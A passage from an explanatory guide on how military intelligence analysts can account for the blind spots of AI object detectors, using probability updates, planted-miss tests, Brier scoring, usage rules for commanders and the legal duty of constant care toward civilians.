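The wrong version is "Imagery shows no launchers in the valley". It leaves out the tool, and readers will assume that somebody looked.

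Students next decide what to request. Running the same detector on tomorrow's image would lower the 35% to 30% at best, and probably by less, because a launcher it missed today will still be under snow tomorrow. An analyst searching the image by eye can look for fresh vehicle tracks leading into the trees, which the detector has no label for. If the analyst would find the unit 70% of the time, finding nothing would lower the 35% to about 14%. Students could also request an imaging radar pass, which works through cloud and at night, but people would have to read the result because the detector wasn't trained on radar images.

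An instructor can borrow the three rounds of NGA's exercise. In the second round, a weather log shows that cloud covered half the valley. This cuts the chance of a detection from 20% to about 10% and raises the probability that the unit is there to 38%. In the third, the developer says it has retrained the model on 200 images of launchers in snow but has not tested it. Students should keep the old estimate and ask for a test, even though the new model may well be better.

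### Scoring the course with planted misses

The best way to test such a course is to measure whether students find more of what a tool missed. Developers already have suitable material, because every test of a detector produces a set of real objects it failed to mark (40 in the exercise above). An instructor can mix images of some of these objects with ordinary unmarked images and count how many the students find.

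A fair trial would randomly assign analysts to take the course now or later, then test both groups on the same images. Suppose each group has 20 analysts, and each analyst gets ten planted misses among 300 images. If the untrained group finds 86 of its 200 and the trained group finds 120, the difference is unlikely to be luck, unless a few unusually good searchers account for it. One person's score is much less reliable, since someone who finds all ten could still be missing a quarter of such objects. Researchers should include types of object that the analysts did not practise on, and repeat the test some months later.

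Counting finds alone would reward analysts who distrust everything. The researchers should therefore also count false reports, and ask for the probability that the unit is there, in some valleys where the tool is reliable and some where it isn't. These answers are commonly marked with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the unit was there, 0 if it wasn't), so lower scores are better. The table shows the average scores of three imaginary students over many valleys like the one in the exercise.

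| Student | Snowy forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts an empty map (says 6%) | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Never trusts one (says 35%) | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Reads the table first | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The test would probably overstate everyone's skill, since ten launchers in 300 images is far more than most analysts would see at work. A force could instead plant missed launchers in analysts' daily work, as airports do with false images of weapons. It would need a reliable way to remove them afterwards so that none ever reaches a real target list.

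### When analysts can't get the answers

Secrecy will often keep analysts from seeing the training table they need, and the model may sit in a registry they can't open. But CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* (2020) notes that agencies have to label classified data internally, mostly by hand, with cleared analysts. Those annotators may work in the same building and could at least tell a colleague whether they remember any launchers in snow.

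Commercial vendors may disclose even less. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that defence contracts should require documented sources for training data, and that programme managers should have the power to reject a system that lacks this documentation, however well it scores. This would help future buyers, but not an analyst whose unit already has the tool.

Such an analyst can test the tool locally. A unit could photograph 20 of its own vehicles parked in snow, with and without nets, and run the detector on the pictures. If the detector found four, its recall on such vehicles would plausibly lie between 6% and 44%. In the exercise, an empty map would then lower the chance that the unit was there from 40% to between 27% and 39%. The result is only a rough guide because friendly trucks differ from enemy launchers, but it would be enough to stop the staff from assuming that an empty map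 means the area is clear. If there is no time for this test, the analyst should leave the estimate at 40% and say that the tool's result did not change it.

Time also limits what checking can achieve. In Gaza, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, which is too short to work through six questions, though a card prepared in advance would still help a little. Training also can't help much when an analyst finds a problem and a senior officer overrides the warning, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

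### Limiting what a tool may be used for

If people can't reliably catch a tool's misses, a commander can restrict its use. Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders set criteria for where and when a unit may use a decision-support tool, and withdraw the tool when conditions change. They compare this to rules of engagement, which already change with the situation. They also want commanders to certify whole units frequently, and each unit to have an AI safety officer who collects failure reports. They think traditional analysis is often more valuable than a tool trained on too few examples for finding rare things an enemy is hiding.

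A rule for snow could let staff act on the detector's finds after the usual checks, but forbid them to drop an area from the search because the detector marked nothing. Unlike a complete ban on using the detector in snow, this would keep the launchers it does find. The rule has few drawbacks, and analysts can follow it without doing any arithmetic. But it depends on somebody knowing that snow is a problem, so it can't protect a unit from a gap that nobody has found.

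### Does the duty of constant care cover bias?

The laws of war may require some of these measures, because they oblige armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The United States and Israel have not ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains this duty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law that binds every state.

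Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that this duty covers bias in military AI. A tool may mistake civilians for threats, for example if its designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where many migrant workers use them. A tool that counts the civilians near a target may also fail to detect some, such as people in wheelchairs, if few appear in its training data. The duty arguably requires a force to consider the whole civilian population, including its differences in age and disability. Checking for such gaps would then be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

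Suppose a tool detects 90% of people on foot and 20% of people in wheelchairs. In a crowd of 99 people on foot and one in a wheelchair, it counts about 89 people, and nobody would notice a problem. At a clinic with five people on foot and 15 in wheelchairs, it counts seven or eight of the 20. A commander who relied on that count could approve a strike that the true count would have ruled out.

The argument is persuasive when a force knows about a gap, or could easily find it, and uses the count anyway. It is weaker for gaps that no reasonable test would have revealed, since the law requires only feasible precautions. Bruun and Bo concede that states and experts have yet to work out what specific measures the duty requires. They also warn that more representative data about a local population may mean more surveillance of it.

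### The cost of waiting

Many officials worry more about moving too slowly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, criticises managers who banned or severely limited generative AI, and warns that adversaries will exploit such tools. Commanders have long accepted that late information can be useless. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule, attributed to General Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, but that waiting for more than 70% often means deciding too late.

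Unaided human judgement is not a safe default either. Bruun and Bo note that biased assumptions led to terrible military decisions long before AI. People also miss rare targets, and without a tool they may have time to search only a small part of the valley.

Small Wars Journal answers that haste can lose more time than it saves. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The reviews that followed caused friction in the coalition that took months to resolve. A few weeks of testing would be a short delay by comparison. This is a good reply to people who want to skip testing before a tool enters service, but it doesn't help an officer who has to decide within the hour.

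That officer can use the corrected probability to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a convoy has to cross the snowy valley, and a radar pass in six hours would settle whether the launchers are there. At a 6% risk, waiting makes sense only if an attack would do at least 16 times as much harm as the delay. At 35%, about three times as much harm is enough. A commander carrying spare parts would probably wait, while one carrying badly wounded soldiers might still go at once, knowing that the risk was about one in three.
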